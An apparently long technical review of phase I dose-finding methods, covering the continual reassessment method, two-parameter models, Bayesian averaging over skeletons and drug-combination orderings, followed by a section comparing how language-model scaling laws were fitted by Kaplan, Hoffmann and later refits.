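Coherence is an ethical requirement, and Cheung warns that meeting it may not help a design estimate the MTD. In Oron and Hoff's simulations on random curves, the CRM never made an incoherent move, while the interval design made at least one in 86.6% of trials with seven doses and 73.5% of those with four. An incoherent move can happen when a trial returns to a dose where few patients have had DLTs. If none of five patients had a DLT there earlier and the sixth has one, the observed rate is 17%. That is below an interval of 20 to 40%, so the next patient gets a higher dose even though the last one had a DLT.

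### Too little information to fit a slope

Iasonos, Wages and colleagues (2016) make the main case against extra parameters in *Dimension of model parameter space and operating characteristics in adaptive dose-finding studies*. They conclude that more parameters are usually counterproductive in these trials. The problems they list are inconsistent parameter estimates, incoherent and erratic dose changes, getting stuck at the wrong dose and, in almost all cases, a lower chance of finding the MTD.

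The inconsistency arises because the CRM tries to give every patient the same dose, while a slope can only be measured by comparing doses. Suppose that n_2 patients have received dose 2 and n_3 have received dose 3. In large samples, the variance of the estimated difference in log odds between the two doses is approximately

1 / (n_2 × R_2 × (1 − R_2)) + 1 / (n_3 × R_3 × (1 − R_3)).

The slope is this difference divided by the distance between the doses on the logarithmic scale. If the trial settles at dose 3, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. Under truth A from the earlier examples, the toxicities of doses 2 and 3 are 15% and 30%, a difference of 0.89 in log odds. If only ten patients receive dose 2, the standard error of that difference stays above about 0.89, however many patients receive dose 3.

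Iasonos and Wages state the general result using the Fisher information, which measures how much can be learned about the parameters from the data. For a two-parameter logistic model in such a trial, the determinant of the information matrix converges to zero, but it would have to grow without limit for the estimates to be consistent. This happens even if the true curve is logistic, so the inconsistency does not depend on misspecification.

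An inconsistent slope does not necessarily lead to the wrong dose, because the estimate at the dose where patients accumulate still becomes accurate. Iasonos and Wages accept that the recommendation might converge to the MTD, but they see no clear way to prove it. Oron and Hoff wrote that there was no proof of convergence for misspecified models with several parameters. Azriel's proof for the one-parameter CRM therefore has no known equivalent for these models.

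### How a two-parameter model gets stuck

One example in the slides uses NeuSTART, a trial with five doses and a target of 10%. None of three patients at dose 1 had a DLT, and one of three at dose 2 did. According to a proof by Cheung, a two-parameter model would recommend dose 1 from then on, whatever happened to later patients at that dose.

With results from only two doses, a two-parameter curve can reproduce both observed rates exactly. It therefore estimates the DLT rate at dose 2 as the observed 33%, 23 points above the target. If no patient at dose 1 has a DLT, the estimate there is 0%, only 10 points below the target, so the next patient also receives dose 1. More patients without DLTs at dose 1 do not lower the estimate for dose 2, because the second parameter lets the curve fit each dose separately. A one-parameter model uses results at one dose to correct the estimate at another.

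By contrast, a trial using a power model with a skeleton of 5% and 10% at the first two doses would return to dose 2 after five more patients had received dose 1 without a DLT.

A second example comes from an anaesthesia trial where the response was pain and the target rate was 20%. None of two patients responded at dose 1, one of three did at dose 2, and the only patient at dose 3 did. Iasonos and Wages say that a two-parameter model would then always recommend dose 2. Fitted by maximum likelihood, the model would in fact move down to dose 1 if more than 40% of patients at dose 2 responded, but it would never return to dose 3. That restriction would probably have done no harm, since the real trial used a one-parameter model and also ended at dose 2, where 3 of 18 patients responded.

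### What simulations show

Iasonos and Wages describe one simulation setting in detail, with four doses, 25 patients, a target toxicity rate of 20% and a one-parameter skeleton of 0.06, 0.11, 0.20 and 0.30. The two-parameter model used invented observations, called pseudo-data, as its prior. They report that it did worse than the one-parameter model even when the true curve was generated from the two-parameter model. But the comparison used only 200 simulated trials, so a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and small differences could be due to chance.

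Other comparisons are less favourable to simple models. Neuenschwander and colleagues found that their approach and the CRM performed about equally well in simulations. *A nonparametric Bayesian continual reassessment method in single-agent dose-finding studies* drops the fixed curve family. Over six true curves with eight doses, its design generally selected the MTD more often than one-parameter power and logistic models did, and was consistently less likely to select too high a dose. It also gave more patients doses below the MTD.

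Trials of drug combinations provide some evidence for simpler models. Models for these trials can include an interaction parameter, which describes how two drugs increase or reduce each other's toxicity. *Using an Interaction Parameter in Model-Based Phase I Trials for Combination Treatments* compared models with and without this parameter, calibrating each model's prior separately, which makes the comparison fairer. The parameter did not improve selection of the correct combination, and leaving it out did no harm even when the true toxicities came from a model that included it.

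On average, the one-parameter CRM already comes close to an imaginary trial where the investigators know every patient's threshold, so a better curve has little room to improve on it. In a comparison that Iasonos and Wages cite, covering 18 settings with 20 to 30 patients, average accuracy was 0.595 for the CRM and 0.655 for the imaginary trial. A flexible model could help much more in a single trial like Neuenschwander's, where the skeleton was far from the truth.

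Two-parameter models are still used despite these arguments. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials by Estimating the Similarity Between* calls the two-parameter Bayesian logistic model the predominant method in the recent literature.

### Estimating each dose separately

The most flexible option is to use no curve and estimate each dose's toxicity from the patients who received it. Such designs cannot get the curve's shape wrong, but they can get stuck below the MTD after one unlucky cohort, as in an example in Cheung's 2010 paper where patients are treated in pairs.

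The risk is also considerable with cohorts of three. Suppose dose 3 has exactly the target toxicity of 30%, and all three patients in the first cohort there have a DLT. The observed rate of 100% is 70 points from the target, while even a rate of 0% at dose 2 is only 30 points away. A design that always picks the dose with the observed rate closest to the target therefore never returns to dose 3.

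All three patients have a DLT in only 2.7% of such cohorts, but two DLTs are also enough. The observed rate at dose 3 is then 67%, and the trial would return to that dose only if the observed rate at dose 2 were even higher. The chance of two or three DLTs is 21.6%. If patients enter one at a time, a DLT in the first patient at dose 3 has the same effect, and the chance of that is 30%.

*Semiparametric dose finding methods* (Clertant and O'Quigley, 2017) proposes a class of designs between the CRM and designs with no curve. The model has a parameter of interest and a nuisance parameter, which the model needs but the trial is not meant to estimate. The class reduces to the CRM under stronger assumptions about the shape of the curve and becomes equivalent to interval designs under weaker ones. The earlier version of the paper, *Semi-Parametrics Dose Finding Methods* (2016), reports that the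 class performs as well as the CRM, and better in some cases.

Designers can therefore choose a point between a rigid curve and no curve by deciding how much a result at one dose should affect the estimates at other doses. The impossibility result of Azriel and colleagues still applies to any semiparametric design that always gives the next patient the estimated MTD.

### Flexible curves need patients at several doses

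The earlier truths B and C show when a second parameter helps. Under truth C, the one-parameter CRM keeps alternating between doses 3 and 4 because it cannot fit both of their toxicity rates, 19% and 45%. A two-parameter curve can fit both once many patients have received each dose, and with a target of 30% it would correctly choose dose 3.

Under truth B, dose 3 is the MTD with a toxicity of 30%, and dose 4 has a toxicity of 38%. Suppose a trial treats three patients at each of the first three doses and none has a DLT, which happens about 17% of the time. Once there have been DLTs at dose 4, a two-parameter logistic curve fitted by maximum likelihood puts the toxicity of dose 3 near 0%. The trial then returns to dose 3 only if more than 60% of patients at dose 4 have a DLT. With the one-parameter model, it would return at about 40%, so here the more flexible curve is more likely to keep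 the trial at the wrong dose.

The same problem occurs in Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011), *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, even though the model in their simulations is correct. Each design gives a start-up group fixed doses and then always chooses the dose that looks best. The best dose is in the middle of a continuous range. The table shows how often trials with yes-or-no outcomes got stuck at the lowest or highest dose.

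| Model and aim | Start-up patients | Stuck after 100 patients | Stuck after 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters, find a target rate | 4 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Two parameters, find a target rate | 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Three parameters, find the peak response | 6 | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Three parameters, find the peak response | 24 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The two aims differ, so the number of parameters may not fully explain the higher rates in the lower half. But within each model, a larger start-up group helped far more than a longer trial. Fedorov and colleagues also tested a design that chooses doses where the prediction is most uncertain, with a penalty for moving too far from the estimated best dose. After 400 patients, none of its trials were stuck, even with the smaller start-up groups.

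A phase I cancer trial can seldom sample patients this way. Sixteen start-up patients would be most of a 25-patient trial, and some of them would have to receive doses that may be too toxic. A trial that uses a two-parameter model therefore has to get much of its information about the slope from a prior. A one-parameter model fixes the shape of the curve in advance. The more flexible model has an advantage if its prior allows for the true slope and there are enough results from patients at several doses to correct that prior.

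## Averaging over several curves

Investigators who do not trust any single skeleton, and have too few patients to estimate a slope, can use several one-parameter curves at once. They use the trial results to weight the curves, then choose the next cohort's dose from the weighted average. Yin and Yuan applied this method, called Bayesian model averaging (BMA), to the CRM in their 2009 paper *Bayesian Model Averaging Continual Reassessment Method in Phase I Clinical Trials*. In their experience, the skeleton was a major obstacle to using the CRM because doctors may have several different guesses about a new drug and be reluctant to pick one.

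### From several skeletons to one dose

Before the trial, the investigators write down several skeletons and give each a prior weight. With K skeletons and no preference among them, each gets 1/K. After every cohort, the calculation has four steps.

1. Fit the power model to the results with each skeleton separately, as in the ordinary Bayesian CRM. This gives one estimate per dose for each skeleton.
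2. Calculate each skeleton's marginal likelihood, which is its likelihood averaged over the prior on the exponent: m_k = ∫ L_k(a) f(a) da.
3. Multiply each marginal likelihood by the skeleton's prior weight, and divide by the total over all skeletons. The result is the posterior weight w_k.
4. For each dose, add up the estimates from step 1, each multiplied by its skeleton's posterior weight. The next cohort's dose is the one whose averaged toxicity is closest to the target.

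The marginal likelihood measures how well a skeleton predicted the results before its exponent was fitted to them. A skeleton therefore gets a low weight if it fits well only with an exponent that is unlikely under the prior.

For safety, Yin and Yuan also let the dose change by only one level at a time, and they stop the trial if the averaged probability that the lowest dose is too toxic exceeds 90%.

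### Two skeletons by hand

Suppose a trial has three doses and a target of 25%. Skeleton A is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and skeleton B is 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. The two skeletons start with equal weights. To avoid an integral, let the exponent be either 1 or 2, with equal prior probability. None of the three patients at dose 1 has had a DLT, and one of the three at dose 2 has.

With skeleton A and an exponent of 1, the likelihood is

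0.95^3 × 0.10 × 0.90^2 = 0.0694.

An exponent of 2 squares every toxicity probability and lowers the likelihood to 0.0097. The marginal likelihood of A is the mean of the two likelihoods, 0.0396. The rest of the calculation is in the table.

| | Skeleton A | Skeleton B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, exponent 1 | 0.0694 | 0.0903 | |
| Likelihood, exponent 2 | 0.0097 | 0.0696 | |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.0396 | 0.0799 | |
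| Posterior weight | 0.33 | 0.67 | |
| Estimate for dose 1 | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| Estimate for dose 2 | 9% | 21% | 17% |
| Estimate for dose 3 | 27% | 39% | 35% |
| Next dose | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With skeleton A alone, the trial would escalate to dose 3, where A's estimated toxicity is only 2 points from the target, but with skeleton B alone it would stay at dose 2. B assigned a higher probability to a DLT at dose 2, so it now has twice the weight of A, and averaging the two also keeps the trial at dose 2.

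The decision still depends on the prior weights. If the doctors had given B a prior weight below about 40%, averaging would have led them to escalate to dose 3 on the same results.

### Selecting one skeleton or dropping the poor ones

Yin and Yuan also tested two variants. For each cohort, the first uses only the skeleton with the highest posterior weight. The second, called Occam's window, drops any skeleton whose weight is below a set fraction of the highest weight (60% in most of their simulations) and averages over the rest.

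After the first six patients in the example, all three methods agree. Selection uses B. Occam's window drops A, whose weight is only about half of B's, so it also uses B alone.

Now suppose the next three patients receive dose 2 and none has a DLT. The weight of B falls to 0.58. B alone estimates 17% for dose 2 and 34% for dose 3. Dose 2 is slightly closer to the target, so selection stays at dose 2. The average is 13% for dose 2 and 31% for dose 3, so averaging escalates. Occam's window readmits A, whose weight is now 72% of B's, and also escalates. Selection ignores A even though the results favour B only slightly, while averaging gives A's lower estimates a weight of 0.42.

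### Simulations with four skeletons

Yin and Yuan simulated trials with eight doses, a target of 30% and 30 patients in cohorts of three. They ran 10,000 trials for each of nine true curves, using these skeletons:

| Skeleton | Assumed toxicity of doses 1 to 8, in % |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6, 8, 12, 20, 30, 40 and 50 |
| 2 | 1, 5, 9, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30 |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 |
| 4 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 65, 70 and 75 |

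The next table gives the percentage of trials that chose the MTD under the eight curves that have an acceptable dose. The means in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

| Scenario (MTD) | Skeleton 1 | Skeleton 2 | Skeleton 3 | Skeleton 4 | Average | Occam's window | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dose 7) | 52.6 | 30.8 | 59.3 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 (dose 6) | 43.6 | 28.4 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 38.4 |
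| 3 (dose 3) | 48.5 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| 4 (dose 2) | 42.6 | 46.7 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.9 |
| 5 (dose 3) | 33.2 | 41.9 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 42.1 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| 6 (dose 5) | 60.3 | 49.7 | 64.2 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| 7 (dose 6) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| 8 (dose 8) | 69.7 | 90.6 | 47.3 | 72.1 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 48.5 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 53.4 |

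On average, using all four skeletons gains only 2 to 5 percentage points over using one of them throughout. The larger benefit is protection against choosing a bad skeleton, since averaging beat the worst one in every scenario, by 4 to 28 points.

Yin and Yuan describe the average as always "quite close" to the best single skeleton. That is fair for six of the eight scenarios, where the gap was at most 4 percentage points. But in scenario 8, skeleton 2 found the MTD in 90.6% of trials, while the average found it in 74.8%.

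In scenario 1, averaging was less safe than using skeleton 3. Averaging led to the selection of dose 8, which has a true toxicity of 50%, in 30.6% of trials, compared with 13.1% for skeleton 3. The mean number of patients with a DLT was 4.7 with averaging and 3.9 with skeleton 3.

Scenarios 1 and 8 are hard to tell apart until late in the trial. Toxicity at the first six doses rises from 2% to 10% in scenario 1 and from 2% to 9% in scenario 8. The curves separate only at dose 7 (30% against 10%) and dose 8 (50% against 30%). A trial that starts at dose 1 and moves up one level per cohort treats 18 patients before anyone receives dose 7, leaving at most 12 to show which curve is right. Skeleton 2's values rise very slowly at the top, so it tends to send trials to dose 8, which is why it does best in scenario 8 and worst in scenario 1. The average keeps part of that tendency in both scenarios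 because the weights have had little chance to change.

In scenario 9, even the lowest dose has a toxicity of 40%, and the right decision is to stop. Averaging stopped 58.7% of trials, about the same share as the single skeletons did (53.6 to 60.7%). Nearly all the remaining trials recommended dose 1 or dose 2.

Selection gives almost the same results as averaging. Yin and Yuan still recommend averaging, because choosing a model from a few patients may be unreliable, and Occam's window requires another arbitrary number. The evidence for selection is mixed in *The Continual Reassessment Method for Multiple Toxicity Grades* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2014). Their design gives a severe side effect more weight than a moderate one, and always uses the most probable of three skeletons. In simulated 20-patient trials with six doses, single skeletons found the MTD in 35.2 to 98.5% of trials under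 one curve, and selection found it in 90.2%. Under another curve, selection found it in 44.7%, less often than any of the three skeletons alone (45.7 to 48.0%), but with 1,000 trials per curve that difference may be due to chance.

### How many skeletons, and which ones

To see the effect of adding skeletons, Yin and Yuan took scenario 5 and started with skeleton 1, the worst of the four there.

| Number of skeletons | Trials that chose the MTD |
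|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2% |
| 2 | 37.6% |
| 3 | 42.0% |
| 4 | 42.1% |
| 5 | 42.9% |
| 6 | 41.8% |

They recommend using three to five skeletons. The gain of about 9 points is partly due to the order in which they added them. Skeleton 3 is identical to the true curve in this scenario, and using it alone found the MTD in 45.7% of trials, more often than any of the averages. If they had started with skeleton 3, adding the others would have lowered the success rate.

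The choice of skeletons also matters when their number is fixed. In a second set of simulations, with six doses and a target of 40%, Yin and Yuan kept the true curve the same and tried four sets of three skeletons. Averaging found the MTD in 71.5%, 63.7%, 64.7% and 69.1% of trials, a difference of up to 7.8 points. Investigators still have to choose the set, although Yin and Yuan write in their abstract that the method "eliminates the arbitrariness" of the skeleton.

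Two skeletons also amount to the same curve if one is the other raised to a power, because the fitted exponent makes up for the difference. Yin and Yuan call such a pair redundant. Doctors who submit an optimistic and a pessimistic guess may therefore have submitted the same curve twice, which gives it roughly double weight in the average.

### When all the curves err in the same direction

For any dose, the averaged estimate lies between the lowest and the highest of the individual estimates. If every skeleton underestimates the toxicity of a dose, the average does too, whatever the weights. Yin and Yuan define the prior weight as the probability that a skeleton matches the true curve, but the weights add up to 1 even when no skeleton matches it. A bad curve can therefore have a weight of 90% if the others are worse.

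Yin and Yuan reran the prostate cancer trial that jumped from dose 3 to dose 6, using three skeletons, one of them the original. After six patients without a DLT at dose 3, their design moved only to dose 4. They count this as a success for averaging, but their design also has a rule against skipping doses. With the prior they used in their simulations, the estimated toxicity of dose 6 at that point was about 21%, 10% and 8% under the three skeletons. All three estimates are below the 30% target, so without the rule the averaged design would also have moved to dose 6.

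At the end of the rerun, maximum likelihood gives these estimates:

| | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed DLT rate | – | 25% | 83% |
| Skeleton 1 | 30% | 40% | 51% |
| Skeleton 2 (original) | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Skeleton 3 | 32% | 41% | 48% |

The three skeletons differ widely, with lowest values of 0.30, 0.07 and 0.01 and highest values of 0.80, 0.53 and 0.30. But toxicity rises only slightly between doses 3 and 4 in all three, so they all overestimate toxicity at dose 3 and underestimate it at dose 4, as does any average of them. Yin and Yuan report that the averaged design chose dose 3, but in these fits dose 2 is closest to the target under every skeleton.

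Their other rerun, of a trial of the drug erlotinib in children with a target of 20%, is also weak evidence. Patients received the same doses under every design. The MTD was 65 mg/m² with one skeleton and 85 mg/m² with each of the other two and with the average. The original trial, which used the 3+3 design, also found an MTD of 85 mg/m², but nobody knows whether that was correct. The rerun does illustrate Occam's window, which dropped the most pessimistic skeleton after the second cohort had no DLTs and brought it back when two of four patients at the highest dose had one.

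### A trial that used averaging

*A phase I study of docetaxel plus synthetic lycopene* (Lilly, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the method and reports the averaged estimates after each patient. The trial combined docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, with 30, 90 or 150 mg of lycopene a day. The target toxicity rate was 20%. One skeleton was 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and the other was 0.08, 0.20 and 0.40.

| Patients analysed | DLTs so far | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 |
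|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0 | 2.2% | 8.5% | 22.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 13 | 1 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 16.5% |
| 17 | 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% |

The first row is the plain average of the two skeletons. The only DLT, a blood clot in the lung, raised the estimate for dose 3 from 3.7% to 16.5%. The final estimate was 10.6%, and the investigators chose dose 3 as the MTD.

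Averaging probably made no difference to that choice. Nobody had a DLT at the two lower doses, and 1 of the 11 patients analysed at dose 3 did. With any increasing skeleton, a maximum likelihood fit to those results gives an estimated toxicity at or below 9% for dose 3. That is under the target, so every skeleton would lead to a recommendation of the highest dose.

### Why the weights stop changing

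In a long trial, the weights eventually identify the best skeleton if patients keep receiving several doses. If the trial settles at one dose, the weights settle too, possibly before they have identified the best skeleton.

Suppose that from some point on every patient receives dose j, which has a true toxicity of R_j. Write p_ki for the value of skeleton k at dose i. Each skeleton can match R_j with its own exponent,

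a_k = ln R_j / ln p_kj.

With many patients at dose j, the fitted exponent for skeleton k approaches a_k. All the skeletons then give the same probability to the results at that dose, so those results cancel when the marginal likelihoods are divided by their total. The weight of skeleton k approaches a value proportional to

(prior weight of k) × f(ln a_k) × Π (p_ki^a_k)^(y_i) × (1 − p_ki^a_k)^(n_i − y_i),

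where the product covers every dose except j, and f is the prior density of the logarithm of the exponent. (Yin and Yuan put a normal prior on that logarithm.) The number of patients at dose j does not appear. Only the prior and the few results from other doses remain.

Suppose that the exponent for the two skeletons in the hand calculation can now take any positive value, with Yin and Yuan's prior. Three patients have received dose 1 without a DLT, and everyone else receives dose 2, which has a true toxicity of 25%. The weight of B then approaches 0.55, and treating another thousand patients at dose 2 would not move it further. The predicted toxicity at dose 3 is 48% under A and 45% under B, but no patient receives dose 3, so these predictions are never tested.

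Yin and Yuan plotted the average weights over 5,000 trials, each extended to 30 cohorts. In scenarios 1 to 3, the weights began to separate after about four to eight cohorts and then levelled off, as the derivation predicts. In principle, the average could also be level while the weights in individual trials were still moving. The weights eventually ranked the skeletons in the order of their performance when used singly, but in scenario 1 this took about 15 cohorts, or 45 patients, and the trials in the main simulations ended after 10 cohorts.

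Weights that stop changing do harm only when the trial is at a dose other than the MTD. This can happen under truth B from the earlier examples, where dose 3 has the target toxicity of 30% and dose 4 has 38%. Suppose the trial averages two earlier skeletons, the original one (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80) and the one calibrated with a delta of 0.05 (0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50). After many patients at dose 4, both match its toxicity of 38%, but the original skeleton puts dose 3 at 18% and the calibrated one puts it at 28%. The trial moves down to dose 3 only if the average estimate for that dose is above 22%, which requires the calibrated skeleton to have a weight of more than 38%.

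That weight depends on the first few patients. If three patients at each of the first three doses have no DLTs, the weight of the calibrated skeleton approaches 28%. The averaged estimate of the DLT probability at dose 3 is then 21%, and the trial stays at dose 4. If one of the patients at dose 3 has a DLT, the weight approaches 41% and the trial moves down. With the calibrated skeleton alone, a long trial would leave dose 4 in either case.

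Under truth C, averaging works much better. With the original skeleton, the trial keeps alternating between doses 3 and 4, so the weights keep changing. If one candidate is the skeleton calibrated with a delta of 0.12, its weight grows until the average recommends dose 3 and stays there, because that skeleton fits the toxicity of both doses fairly well with an exponent of about 1.3.

### Choosing among orderings in combination trials

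In trials that combine two drugs, the candidate models usually differ in how they rank the dose combinations by toxicity. More of either drug makes a combination more toxic, but nobody knows in advance whether a high dose of the first drug with a low dose of the second is more toxic than the reverse. The usual extension of the CRM rearranges one skeleton to fit each candidate ordering, and after each cohort it uses the ordering with the highest posterior probability.

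Chen and Mozgunov prove conditions under which this selection finds the right combination in a very long trial. Including the true ordering isn't enough to guarantee this. They simulated trials of up to 100,000 patients with three levels of each drug, which gives nine combinations and 42 possible orderings, and they included all 42. In four of their nine main scenarios, the share of trials that chose the right combination levelled off at 65 to 75%. In one of these, they also ran the CRM with only the true ordering, and its success rate approached 100%.

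The stalled weights may explain this. Chen and Mozgunov write the log-likelihood per patient as a sum over combinations, weighted by the share of patients who received each one. If nearly all patients receive the same combination, every ordering can match that combination's toxicity, and a wrong ordering's weight stops falling. Their conditions require the right orderings to fit at least as well as the wrong ones at certain other combinations. An ordering counts as right if it puts the correct combination in its true place, with all the less toxic ones before it. The order among the combinations before it, or among those after it, does not matter.

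The particularly bad result mentioned earlier, 15.1% correct after 60 patients, has a different cause, which is that none of the six recommended orderings used there was right in this sense. Including all 42 orderings raised the success rate to 25.2%, close to the 26.1% benchmark meant as an upper limit for such designs in that scenario.

More candidates are not always better, though. Over 19 scenarios, using all 42 orderings gave a geometric mean success rate of 43.7% after 60 patients, compared with 46.1% for three orderings that Chen and Mozgunov picked to cover those scenarios. They also found a skeleton with which using all 42 orderings led to the right combination in the long run in all nine main scenarios, but it slightly lowered the geometric mean after 60 patients, to 42.3%.

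### Averaging over orderings

Selecting one ordering at a time can also produce illogical estimates. *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* (Kovačević, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six combinations and a target of 40%. The twelfth patient received combination 2 and had no DLT. Combination 4 contains the same dose of one drug and more of the other, so its estimated toxicity should have fallen, but it rose from 49% to 56%.

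The new patient had slightly changed the probabilities of the orderings. The design switched from an ordering that had led with a probability of 19.1% to one that now led with 18.4%. Each time, the selected ordering left out more than 80% of the posterior probability. Averaging over all the orderings lowered the estimate for combination 4, and the largest change in any combination's estimate was about 4 points, compared with 23 under selection.

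Kovačević and colleagues call a design estimation coherent if its toxicity estimates fall after a patient has no dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) and rise after a patient has one, for every combination known to be either more toxic or less toxic than the one given. They prove that selecting a single ordering can break this rule only when the selected ordering changes. Averaging over orderings can break it even when the leading ordering stays the same, but they prove that, with two levels of each drug, averaging breaks it by less than selection when both do.

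They then simulated 60-patient trials with four levels of each drug, under 24 scenarios with a target of 30%. In 21 scenarios, at least 90% of the trials that used selection had one or more incoherent changes. With averaging, the highest share in any scenario was 0.14% according to their results section and 3.13% according to their discussion. Averaging also increased correct selections by 5.2% on average and reduced recommendations of overly toxic combinations.

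These gains are larger than those in Yin and Yuan's simulations, where averaging and selection performed almost equally well. This may be because switching between skeletons changes only the spacing of the doses, while switching between orderings changes which doses are assumed to be safer.

The method of averaging also matters. An older method takes a vote of the orderings' recommended combinations, weighted by each ordering's posterior probability. It doesn't average the toxicity estimates, and its rate of correct selection was about 5% lower in the same 24 scenarios. With only two candidates, voting is the same as selecting the more probable one, so in the hand calculation it would have kept the fourth cohort at dose 2, whereas averaging escalated.

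Kovačević and colleagues' proofs concern the coherence of the estimates. They do not show that averaging finds the right combination in the long run in cases where selection fails to.

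## How scaling-law fits go wrong

Researchers fit a scaling law to small AI models and use it to predict how a larger model will perform, usually one larger than any in the fit. A CRM trial, by contrast, gets new results at the dose its curve recommends.

Forecasting what a larger system will be able to do requires predicting its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from the computing power used to train it, its test score from its loss, and its practical abilities from its test score. The evidence is strongest for the first of these predictions.

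### The formula and how researchers fit it

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. If it gave the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. An average loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula

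L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite data.

They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then chose the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The formula gives the lowest loss when

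α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.

At that point, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The table applies this version to two models that used about the same compute, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to a hypothetical one with ten times Chinchilla's compute.

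| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite model | Loss from finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Gopher has too many parameters for the amount of text it trained on. The last row is a typical forecast, in which ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053.

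### Two fits that gave different advice

Hoffmann and colleagues were correcting *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law over eight orders of magnitude of compute. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, so they concluded that developers should spend most of any additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means parameters and data should grow about equally.

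The difference between the exponents matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. With ten times the compute, the recommended model size grows by a factor of 5.4 under Kaplan's exponent and 3.2 under an exponent of 0.50. With a thousand times the compute, the factors are 155 and 32.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice using Gopher's compute budget, for which they predicted a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects. This is good evidence against the earlier advice, although they acknowledge having only two comparable runs at that scale.

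Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and the final loss is lowest when this schedule ends at the same time as the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all models and measured some losses partway through, which made training on less data look worse than it was. They also used much smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

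Two later papers reproduced the earlier result:

- *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to Kaplan's law by copying its batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters. The schedule began with a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens. By the later rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters needs only 1.4 billion tokens in total, so its whole run would fit inside the warm-up.
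- *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) trained no models for its main result. It generated artificial data from Hoffmann's law for 20 model sizes in Kaplan's range, then left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, as Kaplan had. A power law fitted to these data had an exponent close to 0.73.

The second result shows that Kaplan's advice could have arisen even if Hoffmann's law were exactly true. Embeddings make up a much larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones, so leaving them out of the count bends the curve. A straight line fitted to the small models then has the wrong slope for the large ones, even if it fits the small ones well.

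Kaplan and colleagues knew that their scaling laws had to fail somewhere, because two of them eventually conflicted. Their compute law predicted that loss would fall as compute to the power −0.050. But they recommended increasing data so slowly as compute grew that, under their data law, loss could eventually fall only as compute to the power −0.03. The two predictions crossed at about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Gopher's training used 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which is within that range.

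### A fitting error that looked like a wrong curve

One of Hoffmann's three methods, fitting the full formula, implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size. The other two supported about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla used. A reader could have concluded from this disagreement that the formula had the wrong shape.

Besiroglu and colleagues found a simpler cause, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The original optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants, had stopped too early. Besiroglu's team recovered 245 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, dropped five outliers and refitted the same formula. The new fit also led to about 20 tokens per parameter. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical run.

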